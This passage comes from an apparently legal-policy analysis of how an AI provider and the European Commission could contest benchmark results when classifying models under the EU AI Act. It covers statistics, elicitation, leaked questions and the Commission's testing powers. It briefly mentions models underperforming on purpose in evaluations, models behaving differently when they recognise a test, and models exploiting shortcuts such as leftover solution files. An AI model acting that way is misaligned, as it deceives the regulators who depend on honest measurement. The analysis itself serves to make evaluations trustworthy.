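GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the science test but scores 19 points lower on PortBench. A provider contesting a designation and the Commission defending it could therefore both argue in good faith, the provider from the PortBench result and the Commission from the science test.

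GPQA Diamond and OTIS-AIME are close to saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the tests to separate them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. That rule is too lenient, because it would keep OTIS-AIME, where Opus 4.8 is 2.9 points short of the maximum, even though the test hardly distinguishes any of these models. The regulator could fix this by lowering the assumed maximum, which the proposal allows when the answer key is wrong for some questions.

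A model may also have seen the questions during training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which is not public. Leaked questions could explain the difference, but so could PortBench's unusual task. To tell these apart, an evaluator can write new questions in the style of the public test and see whether the score drops. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has set up a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, though it starts with models that process images.

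If the contested model was trained on leaked test questions, its score is too high and the provider has reason to object. The Commission has reason to object if the frontier model was trained on them, because the measured gap between the two models is then too wide.

The best protection against cherry-picking is to fix the list of tests before anyone sees a result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this preregistration and considers it best practice. A provider that files results for only some of the tests it ran will have trouble justifying the omissions.

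### Working out whether chance explains the gap

Suppose a contested model answers 62% of 200 questions correctly and a frontier model answers 69%. The questions are a sample from all those the evaluator might have asked, and another 200 would have given different scores. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays for this reason. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. For a score p on n questions marked right or wrong:

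standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives 3.4 points for the contested model and 3.3 for the frontier model. If the analyst treats the two results as independent, the errors combine like this:

standard error of the gap = √(3.4² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

95% interval = 7 ± 1.96 × 4.7, or about −2 to +16

An interval calculated this way will contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 such comparisons. This one includes both a gap of zero and a gap of 16, so the provider hasn't shown that its model is worse, the Commission hasn't shown that the models are equally good, and whichever of them bears the burden of proof loses.

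Both models answered the same questions, however, and tend to find the same ones hard. The analyst can use this by comparing them question by question. If r is the correlation between their results, the formula becomes:

standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With r = 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.4 points and the interval narrows to about 0.4 to 13.6 points. The interval now excludes zero, so the provider has shown that its model scores lower.

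| | Frontier model right | Frontier model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contested model right | 108 | 16 |
| Contested model wrong | 30 | 46 |

The two models tied on 154 questions. The whole gap between them comes from the other 46, where the frontier model did better on 30 and the contested model did better on 16.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as that of a single model's score. For two models with similar scores, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The provider in this example needs at least 0.43, which is too close to 0.5 for it to simply assume the figure. It has to file both models' results on each question, because the analysis that would win the point can't be done from the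 two totals alone.

Even then the proof is fragile. If the models were equally good, each of the 46 disputed questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 16 would occur 5.4% of the time. The result therefore narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold on this test, although it narrowly meets it when judged by the interval. A Commission statistician would surely point this out.

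### Planning a test that can settle the point

A provider can avoid the problem by asking more questions. To detect a true gap four times out of five, it needs roughly this many:

n = 7.85 × V / gap²

V is the variance of the question-by-question differences, about 0.225 in the example. A gap of 0.07, or seven points, requires about 360 questions. With 200 questions, a provider whose model is seven points behind has only a 55% chance of proving it. Smaller gaps require far more questions. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes about 970 under his assumptions, and he recommends at least 1,000 for new tests.

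Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer it correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang found that this randomness usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so repetition is often worth the money.

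Miller advises against making scores less variable by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, because this can change the expected score. In one of his examples, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

These calculations count against a suggestion in the Joint Research Centre study, where Hobbhahn and colleagues propose saving money by using only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. If models score around 80%, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of nearly six points for the gap between two models' scores, so the test would miss most differences of less than 11 points. It could still exclude weak models, but it is too imprecise to settle a dispute about a model near the threshold.

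### Errors that the interval leaves out

An interval may be narrow only because the analyst has ignored some of the error. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors to allow for this on two reading tests and on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. They rose by 10% on one reading test, tripled on the other, and rose by 88% on the mathematics test. In the example above, an increase of 7% is enough to bring zero back into the interval. The Commission could therefore defeat the provider's proof by pointing out that the 200 questions came from, say, 50 passages.

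The grader is another source of error. When a test has no answer key, evaluators often have an AI model mark the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders mark four models' answers on a safety test. Differences between the graders, including their disagreements about particular answers and their reactions to the wording of the instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result. Across his safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On a multiple-choice test, which needs no grader, most of the error came from the choice of questions.

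A grader that is equally strict with both models affects the gap between their scores much less than the scores themselves. A grader that favours one model's style can distort the gap. The other side can test for this by having people, or a different AI model, re-mark a sample. Using more graders also helps. In Messing's safety example, using three graders and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

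How much error to count also depends on what a party wants to prove. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Using data from 22 leading models, NIST shows that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The Act concerns capabilities, so the wider measure is normally the right one. But if the Commission adopted a delegated act that named a benchmark and a pass mark, the provider would only need to show how its model does on that benchmark's questions.

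### Deciding how close counts as a match

An evaluation can prove that a model scores lower without proving that it doesn't match. The provider's interval starts at 0.4 points, and nobody would keep a model out of the class for being that far behind. Someone has to decide how large a gap rules out a match.

Suppose the limit is five points. The interval from 0.4 to 13.6 includes values on both sides of the limit, so the provider hasn't shown that its model is outside it, and the Commission hasn't shown that the model is inside. If the measured gap stayed at seven points, the provider would need about 2,200 questions to bring the whole interval above five. A provider with a gap of 30 points wouldn't need nearly as many.

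The Commission risks the opposite mistake of treating "no significant difference" as proof of a match. On a 20-question test, hardly any two competent models differ significantly. To prove a match, the Commission needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within the limit, so it too needs a large test.

Each side will want a limit that suits its results, so they should agree on one before testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows this practice in research on a different question. It also tests the same model twice to see how large a difference appears when the model hasn't changed. This check is worth copying because *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, warns that a model's own results can vary by more than the published gap between two models. The spread among models that everyone accepts as leading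 is a reasonable starting point for the limit.

### Whether the test measures the right capability

A precise score is of little use if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that people take without a calculator. The exam uses easy numbers, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

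A party can check a test's validity with data as well as by reading its questions. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models in roughly the same order, and that order should differ from the one produced by tests of something else (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

Many tests fail the second part. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with rankings on other reasoning tests. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, scoring format was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks would agree. Rankings on one widely used test of social bias followed those on reasoning tests more closely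 than those on other bias tests. That test asks, for example, which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say, and a model can get this wrong through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice.

The provider could use these findings to argue that a high "reasoning" score proves nothing about reasoning in particular. The Commission can answer this well if it wants to prove general capability, since tests that all follow one broad ability are quite suitable for that. Its answer is much weaker if it uses the same scores to show a specific danger, because a model that does well on a biology exam may still help an attacker no more than an internet search would. To find out, evaluators have to give people a relevant task and compare those who use the model with those who don't.

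That kind of study is expensive. In another Joint Research Centre study, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the more rigorous safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. This makes sense for routine screening, but in a dispute, a provider that argues its model presents no systemic risk will probably have to pay for such studies whatever the screening shows.

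### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Breaking into a well-protected test server shows that a model can do so, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the model may have refused, misunderstood the instructions, run out of time or lacked a tool it needed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A difference of that size could create or remove the seven-point gap in the example.

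To illustrate how strong the effect is with invented figures, suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous capability.

| Quality of the test | Chance that a capable model passes | Chance that an incapable model passes | After a pass, probability that it is capable | After a failure, probability that it is incapable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little elicitation | 60% | 2% | 97% | 71% |
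| Thorough elicitation | 95% | 2% | 98% | 95% |
| Thorough elicitation, but leaked answers | 95% | 40% | 70% | 92% |

When a model is tested with little elicitation, a pass is nearly conclusive evidence that it has the capability, but a failure still leaves a 29% chance that it does. Thorough elicitation makes a failure almost as informative as a pass. A high score is weak evidence if the answers leaked or the model could use a shortcut, such as a solution file left in the test environment.

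This puts a provider that files a rebuttal at a disadvantage, because it has to rely on low scores. It can strengthen its case by showing how hard it tried to raise the score and that further effort had stopped raising it. It can also show that a model known to be capable scores well in the same set-up. CAISI did something similar when it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its own installation of GLM-5.2 worked.

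A provider might also deliberately make its model underperform in an evaluation. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputational concerns to discourage this, since customers take low scores as a sign of a poor product. That is probably true of scores the provider publishes, but reputation does little to discourage underperformance when the scores go to the Commission in confidence.

Thorough elicitation complicates the comparison, because the prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always marking answers in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. For a finding under the Act, spending equal effort on prompting each model is fairer than using the same prompt for both. If a provider spent a month tuning prompts for the frontier model and an afternoon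 tuning them for its own model, a large gap between the results would not prove that its model was less capable.

### Combining tests that disagree

The Act doesn't specify what to do when a model matches the leaders on some tests and trails on others. Counting wins is a poor method because tests that measure much the same ability don't provide independent evidence. Hobbhahn and colleagues instead calculate a weighted total, taking the weights from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. In their example with four tests, they multiply each score (as a fraction) by its weight, add the results and subtract 5.25. The table applies this formula to an invented model.

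| Test | Subject | Weight | Invented model's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 3.27 | 45% | 1.47 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 | 72% | 1.87 |
| MATH level 5 | Mathematics | 2.30 | 55% | 1.27 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

The last column adds up to 6.39, which gives a total of 1.14. The threshold is GPT-4o's total, 0.99, so the invented model is in the class. If it scored 38% on GPQA Diamond instead of 45%, its total would be 0.91 and it would fall outside the class. Chance can produce a seven-point difference on that test, so chance can change the model's legal status.

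The weights depend on which models and tests went into the analysis, not on each subject's legal importance. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully established what the combined score means. They also offer a simpler score that weights the four tests almost equally. A party can calculate both scores, and if they lead to different conclusions, the model is a borderline case.

CAISI uses item response theory, which comes from the marking of human exams. It assigns each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

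probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

For models given the same questions, the score depends only on the number of correct answers. The formula also adjusts for question difficulty, so CAISI can compare models given partly different tests. CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, then rescaled the results so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance. The method can also estimate missing results, and CAISI's report includes one score, for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a hacking test, that is partly estimated this way. A party that faces such a figure should point out that it was only partly measured.

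A single overall score can hide a dangerous strength, such as skill at hacking. CAISI avoids this by calculating a separate result for cyber capabilities. It found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of a model released in February 2026, while its overall capabilities were similar to those of one released in December 2025. The Commission would do well to copy this for the few subjects in which a strong model could cause large-scale harm. A provider should also file these separate results alongside any overall score.

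### What a usable record contains

A table of scores is not enough to check most of the objections above. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs and the settings that produced them. For a legal dispute, the record should contain at least the following.

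| Item | What to keep | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date, host and any compression | Whether it is the model the provider notified or sells |
| Prompts and settings | Full wording, reasoning effort and temperature, including versions that the evaluator tried and dropped | Whether both models got the same effort |
| Tools and budget | Software available to the model, and limits on time and output | Whether the model failed or merely ran out of budget |
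| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and any attempts to get round them | Whether refusals lowered the score |
| Attempts | Number per question, and whether the score is the average or the best | Whether the two scores mean the same thing |
| Grader | Answer key, person or AI model, with its instructions and its agreement with human markers | Whether another grader would reach the same result |
| Raw transcripts | Every input, output and tool call, including the grader's | Whether the model cheated, refused or made a formatting mistake |
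| Exclusions | Every question or run left out, with the reason | Whether the result survives when they go back in |

The number of attempts can greatly change a result. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it scores about 40% on one attempt and 92% if the evaluator counts the best of five. Both figures are correct, but comparing one model's single-attempt score with another's best-of-five score would be misleading.

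The effect of excluding questions is easier to overlook. Suppose the contested model in the 200-question example refused to answer 12 questions and the evaluator marked them as wrong. Excluding those questions would raise its score from 62% to 66% (124 of 188). If the frontier model's score stayed at 69%, the gap would shrink from 7 percentage points to about 3.

The record should also show which questions the evaluator used to tune the prompts. Tuning a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score makes that score too high. The network therefore suggests looking closely at two to five questions, tuning on 70% to 80% of the total and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. With 200 questions, that leaves only 40 to 60. At 50 questions, the interval in the example would run from about −6 to +20, and the result would no longer prove the provider's claim. The network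 treats these percentages as a rule of thumb, so a provider with a small test should look for other questions to tune on and save all 200 for the final comparison.

CAISI's report is a good model for much of this. It lists the hardware and output limits, and explains that CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version. It also states that the American models ran without their external safety filters during the capability tests. Finally, it discloses that CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which matters when two testers disagree.

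A provider needs the same record for the frontier model as for its own. Competitors rarely publish their models' answers to individual questions, so the provider will usually have to run the frontier model through the public service. It should do this before it files, because the competitor may later change or withdraw the model, and then nobody could repeat the comparison.

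## Settling a dispute over results that do not reproduce

Good records let another team repeat an evaluation, but that team may get a different result. Suppose a provider runs its model on 200 programming tasks and reports a score of 58%, while the Commission runs the same tasks and gets 74%. The most advanced models score 80%, and both sides agree that a model within ten points matches them. The model therefore belongs in the systemic-risk class by the Commission's result but not by the provider's. Chance alone almost never produces a 16-point gap on a test of this size, so the two teams must have done something differently.

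### Real discrepancies and their causes

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished. The following April, Epoch tested the released o3 and found that it solved around 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the results may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), allowed more computation per problem, or used different problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290). There is a limit to how much the choice of problems can explain. If Epoch's set included OpenAI's 180 problems, and o3 solved a quarter of those and none of the others, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%.

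The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested an early version of o3, said that the public version was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the early version scored 76% on the foundation's own puzzles with limited computation and 88% without the limit.

The gap was even wider for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch found 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods, so it could list possible causes but not work out how much each contributed. A regulator that could demand OpenAI's test records would have had a much better chance of working that out.

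A case from September 2026 is clearer because one tester ran the same model both ways. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games and makes it work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness (another word for a scaffold) and 99.9% with an adapter that used OpenAI's own features. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, advertised the higher figure.

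An evaluator can reproduce a developer's score and still reach a different conclusion about the model. DeepSeek's own tests placed its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind the leaders. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, which made a faulty installation unlikely. The two sides had mostly chosen different tests. V4 Pro was six points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, but 33 points behind on a non-public test of abstract reasoning and 34 behind on PortBench. Rerunning either side's tests would not settle this kind of dispute. CAISI had the stronger case because it had committed to its list of tests in advance and included questions that DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen.

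### Isolating the cause

Once the parties confirm that they used the same questions, they can check for the other causes. The first three checks below need no new test runs.

| Possible cause | Check | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Each side marks the other's transcripts | The score changes although the answers haven't |
| Failed runs | Count refusals, timeouts and server errors | One side marked them wrong and the other excluded them |
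| Model version | Compare digital fingerprints of the parameter files, and any compression | The fingerprints differ |
| Chance | Each side repeats its own test unchanged | Its own score moves by nearly as much as the gap |
| Sampling settings | Swap temperature and reasoning effort | The gap shrinks |
| Tools and compute | Swap tools, time limits and token limits | In the lower-scoring test, the model often stops in mid-task |
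| Elicitation | Swap prompts and the number of attempts | The lower score rises with the other side's prompts |
| Leaked questions | Use newly written questions of the same kind | The score drops sharply |

Grading errors and failed runs can have a large effect on scores from small tests. The hardest tier of FrontierMath had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grader had marked correct answers to one of these problems as wrong. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on that tier, 8 of the 48 problems ran into server errors, which were generally counted as wrong answers under its scoring rule.

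Refusals are even more awkward to score. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that in some tests of what GPT-6 Astra could do, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model was able but unwilling. If a model refuses 24 of 200 tasks, counting those refusals as successes instead of failures raises its score by 12 percentage points. Both methods are defensible, so the provider and the regulator should report refusals separately.

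Version differences are easy to miss because a product name may cover several models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that Meta denied in 2025 that it had boosted its Llama 4 scores by testing an internal version, but that its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later said the company had "fudged" the results.

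Forlini also tracked OpenAI's changes to the scores in its Astra announcement. OpenAI raised an older model's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reverting it because the higher figure came from a reasoning-effort setting that customers couldn't buy. The announcement's figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier went from 87.8% to 78% and then 83%. The corrected version of this tier has only 41 private problems, so these percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, a difference of at most four problems.

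OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. Official testers' results vary by similar amounts. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the ExploitBench test, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, put the model's score at 24%. If the second figure has a similar standard error, chance could just about explain the difference.

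Chance matters most when a model rarely succeeds. In the same study, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, another team making ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9^10). The team would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A provider that makes ten attempts without repeating the Commission's single success has therefore shown very little.

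Limits on computation affect strong models more than weak ones, because strong models can use extra time. Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 after more and more models had reached it. CAISI thinks the relatively low scores it measured on SWE-Bench Verified are probably due to token limits, prompts and scaffolding.

Leaked questions can explain a gap between two tests of the same model if one side used public questions and the other used secret ones. If both sides used the same questions, a leak would raise both scores, so it wouldn't normally explain the gap. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the benchmark's problems and can see the solutions to all but 50. If an OpenAI model did much worse on those 50 than on equally hard problems from the rest, that would suggest a leak. With only 50 problems,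 the standard error would be up to seven points, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

### Changing one thing at a time

The provider in the opening example could take its own test and replace one element after another with the Commission's.

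| Change to the provider's test | Score | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 16 points |
| Commission's grader, applied to the old transcripts | 61% | 13 points |
| Released version instead of an earlier checkpoint | 62% | 12 points |
| Commission's reasoning effort | 65% | 9 points |
| Commission's tools and token limit | 72% | 2 points |
| Commission's prompts | 73% | 1 point |

The tools and the token limit account for the largest share of the gap, 7 of the 16 points. If repeated runs vary by about two points, the one unexplained point needs no separate cause, and the one-point effects of the version and the prompts may also be chance variation.

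But the order of the changes can affect the answer. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, and these are some of the results.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Suppose one side tested at low effort with the standard harness, the other tested at maximum effort with the adapter, and their scores differ by 81.1 points. If an analyst changes the effort first, effort accounts for 45.2 points and the harness for 35.9. If the analyst changes the harness first, the harness accounts for 80.5 points and effort for only 0.6. Both calculations are correct, because extra effort helps a great deal with the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter. The parties should therefore run all four combinations where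 they can and report the results for both orders, so that neither side can pick the order that attributes more of the gap to the other's choices.

Once the parties know why their scores differ, they still have to settle which score counts. The Act is about what a model can do, so the higher score is usually better evidence, provided that customers or attackers could realistically use the same set-up. But the leading models have to be tested with that set-up too. A model that scored 60% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness would be almost level with Astra's standard score but 40 points behind its adapter score. In the opening example, the provider's best reply to the Commission's 74% is to ask what the leading models score with the Commission's tools and token limit. The provider loses the point if they score 80%, but may still win if they score 93%.

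### The Commission's power to test a model

A provider can't always choose whether to take part in these checks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the Board of member states' representatives. Point (a) allows an evaluation to check whether the provider meets its obligations, if the information the Commission has requested is insufficient. Point (b) allows one to investigate the systemic risks of models with systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert about a concrete risk.

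A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Before making one, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing. This is the natural time to compare test set-ups, so a provider that expects a dispute should ask for the dialogue.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets the European Commission demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have. This may include the model's parameters, the source code, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, and the provider must remove any technical constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. A tester with such access could turn off filters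 that the public service applies, try more prompts and train the model further. The Commission's score may therefore be higher than any the provider's customers could reproduce.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of the testers' activity, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. It can use its testing powers before opening formal proceedings for a fine, so the first test may take place before the provider has any right to see the file.

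### Whether Article 92 reaches an unclassified model

The two purposes in Article 92 leave it unclear whether the Commission can test every model whose classification is disputed. A model above the compute threshold stays in the class while the Commission considers the provider's rebuttal, so the Commission can test it under point (b). The Commission's power is less clear when it wants to test a model below the threshold to decide whether to designate it under Annex XIII, or a model that left the class after a successful rebuttal.

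Point (b) doesn't fit these models, because it applies only to models "with systemic risk". Point (a) applies to any general-purpose model, but only for checking whether the provider meets its obligations. Providers outside the class have few obligations that a capability test could check. The best candidate is the Article 53 duty to keep technical documentation, which must include the model's evaluation results. If a provider documents a score of 58% and won't explain how it was measured, the AI Office could reasonably test whether the figure is accurate.

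The Commission could go further and argue that it must measure a model's capabilities to find out whether the provider owes the Article 55 duties. That argument is weaker because it would let the Commission test any general-purpose model on that ground, and the restriction in point (b) would then have little purpose.

A qualified alert gives the Commission a better argument. Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its powers, including those in Article 92, "for the purpose of assessing the matter", and an alert may concern whether a model meets the conditions for classification. A provider would answer that Article 92 mentions only alerts about concrete risks. No EU court has ruled on this, but the Commission would probably win, because otherwise the panel could raise a suspicion about a model's capabilities that nobody had the power to test.

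The Commission often won't need the power, because it can buy access to a model's public service or download an open model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The legal question matters mainly for unreleased models and for versions without the public version's safety filters. A provider that doubts the legal basis for a request still risks a fine if it refuses, so it is usually safer to give access while objecting in writing.

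### Independent experts

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When assessing an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and protect the provider's secrets.

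The provider can't veto an expert, only submit "reasoned observations" that the expert fails the Act's criteria of independence, competence and objectivity. To have the expert removed on this ground, the provider must prove the failure "manifestly and unequivocally", and even then the Commission "may" end the appointment but doesn't have to. The regulation sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't pause the test in the meantime. The removal provision mistakenly refers to observations under Article 3(4) instead of Article 3(5), which gives the provider the right to make them. A court would almost certainly read the reference as Article 3(5).

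The provider would have a strong objection to an expert whose largest customer is its main competitor, because a contract can prove the tie. Bias is much harder to prove without documents. The independence criteria concern ties to providers, so they don't stop the Commission from appointing a panel member to test a model after that person has voted for an alert about it. The provider could argue that the vote shows the expert is no longer objective. It would probably fail to have the expert removed, but it should still object so that it can rely on the objection if the test turns out to be poor.

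### Checking a result without logs or questions

If the Commission has had logging disabled and used secret questions, the provider may know only that its model scored 74%. It can't re-mark the transcripts, count the refusals, see which tools the testers used or rerun the test, which rules out most of the checks above. The regulation doesn't require the Commission or its experts to keep their own logs.

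The Commission has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. A provider that sees them can train its next model on them, which would make the test useless for that provider and perhaps for others. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to circulate.

But secrecy also hides mistakes. FrontierMath has mostly private problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. If a carefully vetted test could contain so many errors, a regulator's secret test could too.

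Such errors can hurt a provider that is trying to prove its model is behind. Suppose a share f of the answer key is wrong and every model gets those questions marked wrong. Then:

measured gap = (1 − f) × real gap

If a third of the answer key is wrong, a real gap of 30 points appears as 20. The provider can't detect this from the total scores.

The words "to the extent necessary" are the provider's best argument against a complete loss of logs. The provider could propose that the servers encrypt the logs and only the Commission hold the key. It could also ask the Commission to confirm in writing, before the test starts, that the testers will keep every prompt, answer and tool call. If the Commission refuses both and later relies on a total alone, the provider can at least show that it offered a way to check the result.

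### Comparing the remedies

The Act doesn't give a provider a right to any of the following remedies, but the Commission can agree to them.

| Remedy | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved snapshot | Whether both sides tested the same model | Doesn't explain any other difference |
| Sealed questions shown to outside experts | Faulty answer keys, grading errors and refusals | The provider has to trust experts who can't tell it everything |
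| Joint re-test under an agreed protocol | Differences in settings, tools, prompts and luck | The parties must agree on the protocol |
| Neutral third tester | Distrust between the parties | Few testers are both qualified and free of ties |

The provider should first preserve a snapshot of the model, because the other remedies depend on it. It saves the parameters together with the system prompt, the tools and the software that runs the model, and gives the Commission a digital fingerprint of the files. If anyone changes a single parameter, the fingerprint no longer matches. The parameters can stay on the provider's own servers, so there is no extra copy to steal. The snapshot's answers will still vary somewhat because of sampling and differences in hardware. A provider can't preserve a competitor's closed model, so it should ask the Commission to have the competitor do so.

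Sealed disclosure is the best remedy when the questions are secret. The provider names outside experts, who sign a confidentiality undertaking, inspect the questions and transcripts, and report only the kinds of error they find and how those errors affect the score. They might report, without revealing any question, that 9 of 200 answers in the key were wrong and that correcting them lowers the model's score from 74% to 71%. EU law already lets outside experts see confidential documents in proceedings for a fine, so the Commission should be familiar with the idea. For the most dangerous material, the experts could work at the Commission's premises.

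A joint re-test makes sense when both sides have complete records and still disagree. Before testing, they agree on the snapshot, questions, budget, grader, number of repeats and what result would settle the dispute. Each side may propose its own prompts and tools, and the disputed model and at least one leading model are tested under both set-ups. For example, the parties might agree to count the disputed model as a match if, under either set-up, it scores within ten points of the leader and the interval is narrow enough to exclude a larger gap.

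The parties to a dispute can base their protocol on the best-practice guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that this guidance covers settings, scoring, elicitation, logs and debugging. The network's members agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, but they left open how much evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible while withholding sensitive material such as data on weapons.

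Cost is rarely a good reason to refuse to repeat a test. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each. Even ten repeats of the most expensive run would cost about half a million dollars, which is little for a company that has spent tens of millions on training. Tests with human participants are slower and harder to repeat.

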